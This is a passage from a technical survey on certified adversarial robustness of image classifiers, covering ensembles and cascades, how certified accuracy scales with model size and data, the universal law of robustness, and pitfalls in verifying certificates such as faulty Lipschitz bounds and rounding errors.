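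De Palma cites earlier work that distilled a measure of visual similarity into a 1-Lipschitz network, but leaves distilling classifiers into Lipschitz networks to future research. Nobody seems to have published results for this on ImageNet. The teacher's probabilities would probably need softening first. A teacher that gives the correct class 90% and the runner-up 1% sets a target margin of 4.5, but no training image reached a margin above 2 in Lai and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz networks.

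## Combining several certified networks

Distillation discards the teacher after training, but a second network can also help classify new images. Researchers have combined networks by averaging their scores, choosing one network for each image, or trying networks in turn until one certifies the image. Averaging has raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one to two points. Trying networks in turn produced apparent gains of up to 13 points, which relied on invalid certificates.

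### Averaging the scores

Suppose each network t has a proven lower limit Mₜ on the correct class's lead over some rival class, valid for every input within the radius. The combined network adds up the scores with weights αₜ that sum to 1. Its lead at any input is the same weighted sum of the members' leads, so it is at least

α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + …

If the weighted average of the networks' limits is positive for every rival class, the combined prediction is certified. For example, two equally weighted networks with limits of −0.1 and 0.5 have a combined limit of 0.2, so together they certify an image that the first network cannot certify alone.

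Linear bounds can do better, because they record how each network depends on each pixel. Let two pixels change by δ₁ and δ₂, each at most 0.1 in size, and suppose the leads are at least

0.3 + 3δ₁ + δ₂ for network A and 0.3 − 3δ₁ + δ₂ for network B.

Each lead could fall to −0.1, so neither network is certified. In the average, the δ₁ terms cancel and the lead is 0.3 + δ₂, which is at least 0.2, so the average is certified.

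Multiplying a network's scores by ten changes none of its predictions, but it does change the combined limit. In the first example, it would turn −0.1 into −1 and the combined limit into −0.25. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, 2019) therefore divides each network's scores by the average constant term in its bounds, which is 0.3 for A and B. Networks that are 1-Lipschitz already share a scale, and their average is also 1-Lipschitz. If two of them have margins of 0.1 and 0.5 over the same runner-up, the average has a margin of 0.3 and a certified radius of 0.21, which is enough to certify the prediction at radius 36/255.

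Zhang and colleagues' method, RobBoost, chooses the weights that give the largest certified leads on the training images. It adjusts one weight at a time and needs only two or three rounds. Before the search, they set aside every pair of image and rival class that all members certify or that none does, leaving about 30% of the pairs on CIFAR-10. The example with A and B shows that, contrary to what they argue, an ensemble can help when every member fails, so the search may have missed some gains.

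They combined eleven small networks with different architectures, 10 MB in total, and compared the combination at 8/255 with a single 40 MB residual network. The table also includes the residual network's published result at 2/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven networks, equal weights | 61.7% / 48.3% | 37.1% / 25.5% |
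| Eleven networks, RobBoost weights | 65.2% / 50.5% | 39.1% / 25.7% |
| One larger residual network | 68.3% / 53.9% | 28.7% / 21.8% |

The ensemble performs better at the larger radius and worse at the smaller one. Its clean accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, so they probably come from only 256 test images and could be off by several points.

An ensemble gains less when its members are similar. Zhang and colleagues trained five networks with one architecture, each on a random 80% of the pixels. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the best network certified 45.3% of test images and the ensemble certified 46.4%. They also trained the members in sequence, keeping the earlier networks fixed and training each new one to minimize the loss on the combined bounds. This raised certified accuracy from 48.8% to 50.5%, and most of the gain came from the first two or three networks.

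Slopes cancel only if the members differ, so it makes sense to train for differences directly. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang et al., 2022) does this with Diversity Regularized Training and certifies the averaged network by randomized smoothing. It reports higher certified accuracy against ℓ2 changes than earlier single networks and ensembles, on datasets up to ImageNet.

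### Choosing a network for each image

Certified training lowers clean accuracy on every image, including those that will never be certified. ACE, an architecture from *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021), avoids part of this loss by using a selector to send each image either to a certified network or to an accurate "core" network that has no certificate.

A certificate for the whole system needs two proofs that hold at every input within the radius:

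- The selector always chooses the certified network.
- The certified network always predicts the same class.

Without the first proof, an attacker could keep the certified network's answer the same but change the image just enough to send it to the core network, which may be easy to fool. A proof that both networks always give the same answer would also be enough, but the core network is usually too large for such a proof. The published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, comes with advice to turn off attempts to certify the core network.

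The selector can be a separate network trained with certified training, or a threshold on the entropy of the certified network's output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. An image with class probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39, while one with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has an entropy of 1.09. With a threshold of 0.4, only the first image goes to the certified network. To certify that choice, a verifier has to prove that the entropy stays below 0.4 for every perturbation within the radius.

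On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, ACE reached 90.1% clean and 27.5% certified accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, the later method MTL-IBP reached 78.8% clean and 64.4% certified accuracy. ACE is therefore useful mainly when clean accuracy matters most but certifying some of the images is still worthwhile.

ACE cannot certify more images than its certified network does alone. With the best networks described earlier, it could certify, at 1/255, at most about 31% of images on TinyImageNet and 14% on downscaled ImageNet. The code allows the certified network to take smaller images than the core network, so a certified network for 64×64 images could be combined with an ordinary classifier for full-size photographs.

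*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents a version for randomized smoothing and tests it on ImageNet. The system smooths both the selector and the certified network, and its radius is the smaller of the two. Because either statistical test could fail, each gets half of the permitted error rate. The certified network was a ResNet50 and the core network an EfficientNet-B7. The last column of the table is the share of images for which the selector provably chooses the certified network throughout an ℓ2 radius of 1.

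| Entropy threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 1 | Selector certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (core network only) | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 35.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| 1 (smoothed network only) | 57.2% | 42.2% | 100% |

Users can change the threshold after training. Lowering it from 1 to 0.3 raises clean accuracy by 11.6 points and reduces certified accuracy by only 3 points. At a threshold of 0.1, the selector sends 45.0% of unchanged images to the certified network, but that choice is not provably stable at radius 1 for 13.2% of all images.

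### Why cascades fail

Wong and colleagues proposed cascades in the same 2018 paper as their random projections. They had noticed that bound-based training left many filters at exactly zero, so the networks were not using their full capacity. To address this, they trained each additional network only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time, the cascade tries the networks in order and returns the answer and certificate of the first one that certifies the image. If none does, it returns the last network's answer without a certificate.

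On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, reported certified accuracy rose from 53.9% for one residual network to 63.6% for a cascade, close to what MTL-IBP reached years later. Clean accuracy fell from 68.3% to 64.1%.

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a cascade's certificate can be false even when every member's certificates are correct. A one-dimensional example with a radius of 1 is enough to show this. The cascade runs network A before network B. Network A predicts "cat" below 0 and "dog" above it, while network B predicts "cat" below 3 and "dog" above it. Each network can certify any input more than 1 away from its own threshold.

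| Input | Network A | Network B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | dog, not certified | cat, certified | cat, "certified" |
| 1.2 | dog, certified | cat, certified | dog, "certified" |

The two inputs are 0.4 apart, yet the cascade gives them different answers and certifies both at radius 1. B's certificate at 0.8 proves that B's answer is stable, but not that the cascade will keep using B. The cascade selects a network by checking whether A certifies the input, and it lacks the proof that ACE requires for its selector.

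In the example, A can certify "dog" at a nearby input only if it already answers "dog" at the original, because the original lies within the certified radius. An attacker therefore needs to try only the members that already disagree with the cascade, plus the last member, which can answer without a certificate. Mangal and colleagues' attack uses PGD to make the chosen member more confident and the earlier members less confident, so that the earlier members fail to certify the changed input.

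They attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. The table shows the ones built from the "large" convolutional network. Attack success is the share of supposedly certified, correctly classified images on which the attack changed the cascade's prediction.

| Dataset and radius | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed certified | Attack success | Cascade's accuracy under attack |
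|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 95.6% | 96.3% | 86.4% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 16.0% | 20.8% | 17.7% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 2.7% | 57.2% |

Across all the cascades, the attack succeeded on 82% to 89% of such digit images and 10% to 18% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞ changes, and on about 3% to 4% under ℓ2 changes. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best member, but their figures show this in only seven of fifteen cases, all on digits. On CIFAR-10 the cascades may be more robust than their members, but nobody has proved it, and a stronger attack could further lower their accuracy under attack.

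The released residual cascades for ℓ∞ contained only one network each, so Mangal and colleagues could not attack the cascade that produced the 63.6% figure. That figure still relies on the same faulty rule, so it is not a valid certified accuracy.

### Voting as a repair

Mangal and colleagues replace the sequence with a vote. Every member votes for a class, possibly with different weights, and the result is certified if

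certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one other class.

Certified votes cannot change within the radius. The condition ensures that the winner keeps its lead even in the worst case, where every uncertified vote moves to the strongest rival. In the example above, B's certified vote for "cat" at 0.8 only equals A's uncertified vote, so the ensemble correctly issues no certificate.

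*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) gives a similar rule for equal votes, requiring certificates from more than half of the members. It also points out that such a rule underestimates robustness, because one changed image would have to fool several members at once.

When three members have equal votes, the vote certifies an image only if at least two members certify it, so it can certify at most 1.5 times as many images as an average member. Mangal and colleagues describe a case that reaches this limit. Each member certifies a different set of 50 out of 100 images, and exactly two members certify each of the first 75, so the vote certifies 75%.

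Real networks fell far short of this. Wong and colleagues had trained their later networks on images the earlier ones failed to certify, so several networks rarely certified the same image. For the large network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a vote with equal weights certified 18.1% of images, compared with 52.7% for the best member. When Mangal and colleagues learned the weights from data, the first network received 99.4% of the weight, and the ensemble only matched that network's result.

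They then trained three small networks on all the images with different random seeds, but these were too similar for voting to help. An equal vote reached 43.5% certified accuracy at 2/255, while the best member alone reached 46.4%. Voting never beat the best single network on certified accuracy in their experiments, even though it requires running every member on every image. Voting also ignores the size of each member's margin, which may be why averaging did somewhat better with similar networks.

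### An ensemble or one larger network

An average of two networks is a larger network whose halves connect only at the final sum. A single network of the same total width could represent it, so averaging can do better only if training the wider network works less well than training the two separately.

Wong and colleagues' single networks allow a rough comparison on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters | Time per epoch | Certified at 2/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
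|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 million | 48 s | 47.3% | 20.8% |
| Large | 2.5 million | 466 s | 53.4% | 16.6% |
| Residual | 4.2 million | 1,685 s | 53.9% | 21.8% |

At 2/255, the large network took ten times as long per epoch as the small one and scored 6 points higher. Zhang and colleagues' five similar networks took about five times as long as one and added 1.1 points, so the larger network looks like the better use of computation. But the residual network took 3.6 times as long as the large one and added only half a point. At 8/255 the large network did worse than the small one, and this is also the radius at which Zhang and colleagues' ensemble beat the larger residual network.

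Averaging is therefore most promising where making the network bigger no longer helps, as with CNN-7 on TinyImageNet. Nobody seems to have published results for averaging several CNN-7 networks on TinyImageNet, or several LipNeXt networks on ImageNet.

### Ensembles under randomized smoothing

Smoothing can certify any classifier, so an ensemble needs no new proof. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) explain in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* that an ensemble's scores vary less under noise than a single network's, so the top class wins on more of the noisy copies of the input. With noise of σ = 0.5, raising that class's probability from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the certified radius from 0.64 to 0.82.

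Horváth and colleagues combined 3 to 10 networks and raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best member on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, without shortcuts, ten networks need ten times as many passes as one.

*CEAR* (2026) compares several ways of combining the outputs of an ensemble's members. At radius 1 with σ = 0.5, its best version certifies 85% of images, compared with 84% for an earlier ensemble and 77% for a single network. These rates are so high that the dataset is probably much easier than ImageNet.

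Another 2026 paper, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, studies a different threat, in which an attacker changes the training labels. Against this attack, one network trained on all the data had significantly higher certified accuracy than an ensemble whose members each trained on a separate part. There seems to have been little work since 2022 on combining networks trained with interval or Lipschitz bounds.

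## How certified accuracy grows with parameters, data and compute

On a subset of ImageNet, making a 1-Lipschitz network four times larger has added 3 to 4 points of certified accuracy, with no sign yet of levelling off. On the CIFAR datasets, extra training images have helped more than extra parameters. Nobody seems to have varied images and parameters together on ImageNet, so dividing a budget between them still takes some guesswork.

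### Wider and deeper LipNeXt networks

Hu and colleagues ran their scaling experiments on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes because they lacked the computing power for all 1,000. The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1. The parameter counts come from the formula 2 × depth × width².

| Parameters | Depth 32, varying width | Width 2,048, varying depth |
|---|---|---|
| 67 million | 22.9% (width 1,024) | 22.4% (depth 8) |
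| 134 million | 24.5% (width 1,456) | 24.7% (depth 16) |
| 268 million | 26.2% (width 2,048) | 26.2% (depth 32) |
| 537 million | 28.2% (width 2,896) | 26.9% (depth 64) |
| 1.07 billion | 30.0% (width 4,096) | 26.8% (depth 128) |

Widening the model to four times as many parameters adds 3.3 points of certified accuracy, and deepening it to the same size adds 3.8. A second fourfold increase adds 3.8 points through width but only 0.6 through depth, where growth stops at 64 blocks.

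Another experiment by Hu and colleagues casts doubt on how much certified accuracy levels off with depth. They kept the size at about a billion parameters and varied the depth and width. Certified accuracy was 28.6% at depth 8, 29.2% at 16, 30.0% at 32, 29.6% at 64 and 28.9% at 128. The 128-block network has the same depth and width as the one that scored 26.8% in the table, and Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, going from 32 to 128 blocks in the table adds 2.7 points instead of 0.6. Widening is the better choice either way, and the exact shape matters little at this size.

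Under interval bounds, by contrast, a similar fourfold increase in CNN-7's parameters added less than half a point on TinyImageNet.

### Extrapolating from five networks

The five widths cover only a sixteenfold range of parameter counts, and three very different curves fit all five results to within 0.3 points. The first is a straight line that gains 1.8 points per doubling of parameters, the second multiplies certified accuracy by 1.07 per doubling, and the third never rises above 45%. Certifying 50% of the images from these 400 classes would take about 2.6 trillion parameters according to the first curve and about 200 billion according to the second, and would be impossible at any size according to the third.

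*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the same problem in scaling laws for language models, where many different values of the law's parameters fit the measurements almost equally well. The LipNeXt results are good evidence for the effect of one more doubling in model size but poor evidence for the effect of ten. On all 1,000 classes, doubling from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by a factor of 1.06, so the scaling curve had no sharp bend up to that size.

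### More images or more parameters

The CIFAR results allow a fairly direct comparison of the effects of model size and data, because Hu and colleagues changed them separately. The first column of results below shows the change in certified accuracy when they enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without using generated images. The second shows the change when they added generated images to the larger network's training data.

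| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Four times the parameters | Generated images added |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | +2.0 | +6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | −2.6 | +11.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | +2.8 | +7.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 108/255 | +0.4 | +5.3 |

Adding data helped more than adding parameters in every row, and the extra parameters lowered certified accuracy at the larger radius on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, which has twice as many images, the same increase in model size added about 3 points at both radii.

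Training on generated images and using a much larger model have given almost the same certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255. The 86-million-parameter BRONet reaches 40.7% with generated images, and the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 41.2% without them. The designs differ in other ways, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how many parameters the generated images can replace.

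BRONet has about 25 times fewer parameters to store than the largest LipNeXt, but it isn't necessarily faster to train. If it processed generated images as quickly as real ones, an epoch covering all of both would take about 27 minutes, compared with 17.8 minutes for the largest LipNeXt. Lai and colleagues also had to generate those images, at 512×512 pixels.

### Five points per doubling of the data

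Prach and Lampert measured the effect of the number of real training images by training on subsets of CIFAR-10. They trained for proportionally more epochs on smaller subsets, so every run used the same amount of computation. They tested 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks, an eight-layer network made only of dense layers, and a classifier for randomized smoothing.

Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose by about 5 percentage points with each doubling of the training set. One convolutional network certified 62% of test images after training on all 50,000 images. At that rate, it would certify about 57% after training on 25,000 images and 52% after training on 12,500. When trained long enough, a dense network performed about as well as the convolutional ones, which is unusual in image classification.

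The rule can't hold forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Prach and Lampert describe the full curve as S-shaped. It is almost flat on small subsets of CIFAR-100, where accuracy is close to chance, and again on handwritten digits, where it is close to perfect. CIFAR-10 lies on the steep part in between.

The CIFAR-10 curve might flatten when generated images are added. A million images is 4.3 doublings from 50,000, so the rule of 5 points per doubling gives an increase from 62% to about 84%. Even the much larger and carefully tuned *Recipe* network reached only 78.1%, and LiResNet gained less than 3 points from a million images in Altstidl and colleagues' experiments.

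The bend has at least two possible causes. The generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so its images are less useful for training than new photographs. The networks may also have been too small or too restricted to use the extra images. Prach and Lampert found that gains from generated data faded when they kept the size of their 1-Lipschitz networks fixed. But the estimated accuracy of randomized smoothing kept rising as they added the same images, so the images still contained something useful to learn.

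Prach and Lampert trained the dense network for 3,000 epochs on only the original 50,000 images, without augmentation. It certified nearly every training image even at radius 1 but did much worse on test images, so the number of parameters was not the limit. Longer training on a fixed dataset also helped, but by less and less.

One of two informal explanations for the logarithmic growth rests on the assumption that the prediction for a test image depends mainly on its few nearest training images. The chance that the nth training image becomes one of them is proportional to 1/n. These chances add up to about the same total from n to 2n for any n, so each doubling of the training set adds about the same number of useful images.

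The other explanation uses the distance from a test image to the nearest training image. With n training images, this distance should shrink like n^(−1/d*), where d* is the number of directions in which images really vary. Prach and Lampert estimate from CIFAR-10 that d* is about 28. Doubling the dataset then shortens the distance by only 2.4%, and halving the distance takes 2²⁸, or 268 million, times as many images. They calculate that it would take at least 10³¹ training images for a typical test image to have one within a distance of about 1. Brau and colleagues also doubt that adding data can keep working indefinitely.

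### The universal law of robustness

A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, suggests that robust networks need far more parameters than ordinary ones. Let a model with p parameters fit n training examples, each with d input values, more closely than the random noise in the labels should allow. Its Lipschitz constant L is then at least of the order of

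√(nd/p).

Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about n·d parameters, whereas merely fitting the examples takes about n.

The proof starts with a single function, chosen before seeing the data. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any function with a small Lipschitz constant L almost constant over most inputs. The probability that such a function matches n random labels on d-dimensional inputs is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

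This result is the best possible up to constants and logarithms, because a model can store all n examples in n(d + 1) numbers and place a smooth bump of the right height around each. Distillation does not avoid the requirement, since Bubeck and Sellke show that a small student gains at most a logarithmic factor from a large teacher.

For ImageNet, the answer depends heavily on what counts as n and d.

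| Images | Dimensions | n·d |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | about 200,000, reduced by "a couple" of orders of magnitude | 10 to 100 billion |
| 1.28 million | 150,528, one for each colour value | 193 billion |
| 1.28 million | 1,505, a hundredth of the colour values | 1.9 billion |
| 1.28 million | 40, an estimate of the intrinsic dimension | 51 million |

The first row is Bubeck and Sellke's estimate. It assumes 14 million images, about eleven times as many as the 1,000-class training set used for the results here. The largest LipNeXt matches the parameter count in the third row, and even the original LiResNet reaches the count in the last. Bubeck and Sellke call such estimates highly speculative. For handwritten digits, the same method gives 1 to 10 million parameters, while robust accuracy in earlier experiments rose sharply at around 200,000 and kept improving up to 3 million.

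Another difficulty is that the theorem applies only when the labels are noisy and the network fits that noise. Without noise, a small, smooth classifier might fit the labels perfectly. Even with noisy labels, a network might stop short of fitting the noise, for example because of early stopping. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the errors of a good ordinary model as the noise level, but this is a guess.

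The size of the certified radius matters even more for this account. The n·d figure applies when L is about 1 and images are scaled to a length of about 1. If colour values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, a 224×224 photograph would typically lie 97 away from the average image. If a score can fall from 1 to 0 over a distance of 36/255, its slope can be about 7, or about 690 after scaling. The required number of parameters is divided by the square of L, so it falls from 193 billion to about 400,000. This is a rough estimate, because real colour values are strongly correlated and the theorem leaves out constants. Still, a shortage of parameters in the theorem's sense probably does not explain the low certified accuracy at this radius.

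Prach and Lampert's dense network provides similar evidence. It fitted the CIFAR-10 training set robustly with roughly 70 million parameters, about half of n·d.

Later theorems change the assumptions more than the practical advice. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any bounded data but gets the weaker limit √(n/p), which for ImageNet requires only about 1.3 million parameters at L = 1. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the n·d requirement from numerical predictions to classifiers. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) keeps the original limit under a weaker form of isoperimetry, with an extra condition on the model. The bound on the weights can't be dropped in general, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that break the law. For two-layer networks, *A law of robustness for two-layer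 neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law without that bound, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Adversarial training has something that certified training lacks, a scaling law fitted to size and data together. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They attacked the test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and fitted the loss with

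loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and E is the loss that no amount of either can remove. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images.

Training computation is proportional to N × D. For a fixed budget C, the formula gives the lowest loss when N grows like C^0.48 and D like C^0.52. If the budget quadruples, the size of the network and the number of images should therefore each about double. A simpler fit to the lowest-quality images gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so more of the budget should go to the network when the extra images are poor.

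Bartoldson and colleagues tested the advice by training a network of 79 million parameters on more images, with the same training budget as the previous record network. Theirs reached 71.59% empirical robustness, compared with 70.69% for the previous record network, which had 267 million parameters. Their best network, trained with a larger budget, reached 73.71%.

The same law predicts an accuracy ceiling near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the researchers used for their best network. They traced the ceiling to the attacks. Three of them looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the network and often could not recognize the original class either. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%.

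This ceiling probably does not apply to the usual Lipschitz benchmarks, which use much smaller perturbations. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, twelve times the customary ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Changes as small as 36/255 should rarely alter what a picture shows. The equal split between model size and data also may not hold for certified networks, because the Lipschitz limit changes how much they overfit.

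Other studies of scale and attacks give mixed results. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that larger adversarially trained models did not bring proportionate gains. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 existing vision models under visible changes such as geometric masks. Attack success rates were 3.2 points lower with ten times the data and 13.4 points lower with ten times the parameters. The larger models tended to have more training data, so these figures partly measure the same thing. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger text classifiers needed less adversarial training, relative to their pretraining, to reach a robustness target.

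### Finding the limit for a particular network

Without a joint scaling law for certified training, two smaller runs can show roughly whether more parameters or more images would help more. One run uses half the planned number of parameters, and the other uses half the planned training images with the same number of epochs. Each takes about half the computation of the full run. If certified accuracy drops by 4 points with half the images and by 1 point with half the parameters, adding images is the better choice, provided that new images of similar quality are available. Differences below about half a point could come from the random seed. Doubling the planned amount will often change accuracy by less than halving it did, since most of these curves eventually flatten.

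## Checking that a large network's certificates hold

If a verifier runs out of time or tests too few images, the reported certified accuracy is inaccurate. If a program underestimates a Lipschitz constant or ignores rounding errors, the certificates themselves can be false. In one demonstration, a program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% for a network whose true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

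### Branch-and-bound after training

For networks trained with expressive losses, branch-and-bound handles the images that fast bounds can't certify and attacks can't break. The verifier picks an undecided ReLU, one whose input could be positive or negative within the radius, and considers the two cases separately. In each case that ReLU is a plain linear function, so the bounds become tighter. If they are still too loose to certify the image, the verifier splits another ReLU.

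The earlier function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how this helps. Suppose x lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the prediction is stable if the sum stays below 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU separately by 0.4, so its bound on the sum is 0.8 and the proof fails. Splitting the range at x = 0 completes the proof, because one ReLU is zero on each side and the sum is therefore at most 0.4.

A network with n undecided ReLUs can have 2ⁿ cases to check. Thirty undecided ReLUs can give about a billion cases, which would take 12 days to check at 1,000 per second. Large networks have many more undecided ReLUs. In Shi and colleagues' CNN-7 for CIFAR-10, about 3% of units were undecided, which would be roughly 1,000 in the last convolution alone. Verification is possible only because the bounds often settle a case after a few splits.

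De Palma counts an image as a failure if the verifier hasn't settled it within 600 seconds, so the time limit can only lower the score. Raising the limit helps slowly, since ten times as long allows only about three more rounds of splitting if every case must be split again. The verifier also gets through more cases in 600 seconds on an A100 than on a GTX 1080 Ti, and De Palma's cluster had both. Earlier work with the same verifier allowed 1,800 seconds.

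If every image used its full 600 seconds, 10,000 images would take 69 days on one GPU, and the 50,000 evaluation images of downscaled ImageNet would take 347 days. In practice, most of the time goes to images that resist attacks but have no certificate. For the distilled CC-Dist networks, these make up 4.2% of downscaled ImageNet, or about 2,100 images. At 600 seconds each, they would take 14.7 days, while De Palma reports roughly 12 days for verification on this dataset. The same calculation for TinyImageNet gives 3.3 days.

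Attack-trained networks are much slower to verify. De Palma's attack-trained CIFAR-10 teacher for radius 2/255 has 73.26% empirical robustness, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. At the same speed, verifying the full test set would take about 50 days.

### The first 500 images

Testing a subset saves time, but the choice of images matters. The table compares two scores for the first CC-Dist run on each benchmark.

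| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Certified, first 500 images | Certified, all images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.4% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.8% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.6% | 27.88% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 5.6% | 13.96% |

The full-set scores are close to the six-run averages given earlier, so these runs were not unusual. The TinyImageNet network certifies twice as large a share of images as the other network, but testing only the first 500 images would put the ratio at almost six.

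Chance cannot explain the downscaled ImageNet result, because the first 500 images are 8.4 points off and a random sample of 500 would have a standard error of 1.6 points. One possible reason is that the files are ordered by class. Both datasets have 50 evaluation images per class, so the first 500 would then cover only ten classes.

A random sample removes this bias, but with 500 images the margin of error is still about 3 points. Reducing it to half a point on downscaled ImageNet would require about 13,500 of the 50,000 images. Distillation raised certified accuracy on that dataset by only 0.6 points, which a small sample could not have detected reliably.

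### Bounding the Lipschitz constant from above

A Lipschitz certificate needs one forward pass, so testing every image is easy. The risk is underestimating the Lipschitz constant L, which makes every certified radius too large.

Power iteration, which LiResNet uses during training, estimates a matrix's largest singular value by measuring how much the matrix stretches one trial vector. The matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than this value, so the estimate may be too low but is never too high.

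Gram iteration approaches the largest singular value from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which cannot be smaller than the largest one. Each round replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value and makes the largest more dominant. After n rounds, taking the square root of the Frobenius norm n times gives an upper bound on the original matrix's largest singular value.

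The table shows the results of applying both methods to the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose largest singular value is 2. Power iteration starts from the vector (0.01, 1).

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.002 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.037 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.368 | 2.000 |
| 4 | 1.898 | 2.000 |
| 5 | 1.993 | 2.000 |

The power estimate barely changes in the first round, so a program that stops when the estimate settles could stop at half the true value. Starting from (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 1 forever. Even small errors matter in deep networks. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of twelve layers, a claimed radius of 36/255 is really about 32/255.

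Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices, which takes much more computation than the matrix-vector products in power iteration. It therefore makes sense to use power iteration during training and Gram iteration once afterwards.

### Faults in a certification program

A program can be wrong even when the theorem it implements is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three exploitable faults in the code that Leino and colleagues released for GloRo, the training method behind LiResNet.

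The most dramatic error was in power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before rescaling the vector. When the weights are very small, this number can be larger than the length, which makes the estimated constant far too low.

To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary network for MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then gave a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the program had certified all 8,682.

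Another fault was that the program excluded every class tied for the top score from the list of rivals, when it should have excluded only the top class. An image with equal scores for all classes therefore had no rivals and received a certificate at any radius, although the smallest change could alter its prediction. Tobler and colleagues could construct such inputs for all three image classifiers they tested. The last fault was that rounding could turn the constant for a network with extremely small weights into zero, so that every input was certified.

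Their replacement uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and the proof checker Dafny confirmed that the code meets its specification. On normally trained networks, its certified accuracy was only 0.01 points lower than the faulty program's on MNIST and 0.22 points lower on CIFAR-10. The faults therefore do not imply that earlier GloRo results were badly wrong. But exact fractions are slow, and computing the bounds for a small CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

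Attacking the certified images is a useful extra test, because one successful attack proves that a certificate is false. This test would have immediately shown that the 98.42% claim was wrong. However, finding no adversarial example does not show that the program is correct.

### Rounding errors

Even the verified program assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. In practice, networks round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) raises this objection to neural network verifiers in general, including those that are sound for the full-precision model.

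Murray (2026) found in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the verified program issued false certificates. For normally trained 32-bit networks, these appeared only at tiny radii, up to about 0.000002. At the usual radii, a search found no ordinary test image with a false certificate.

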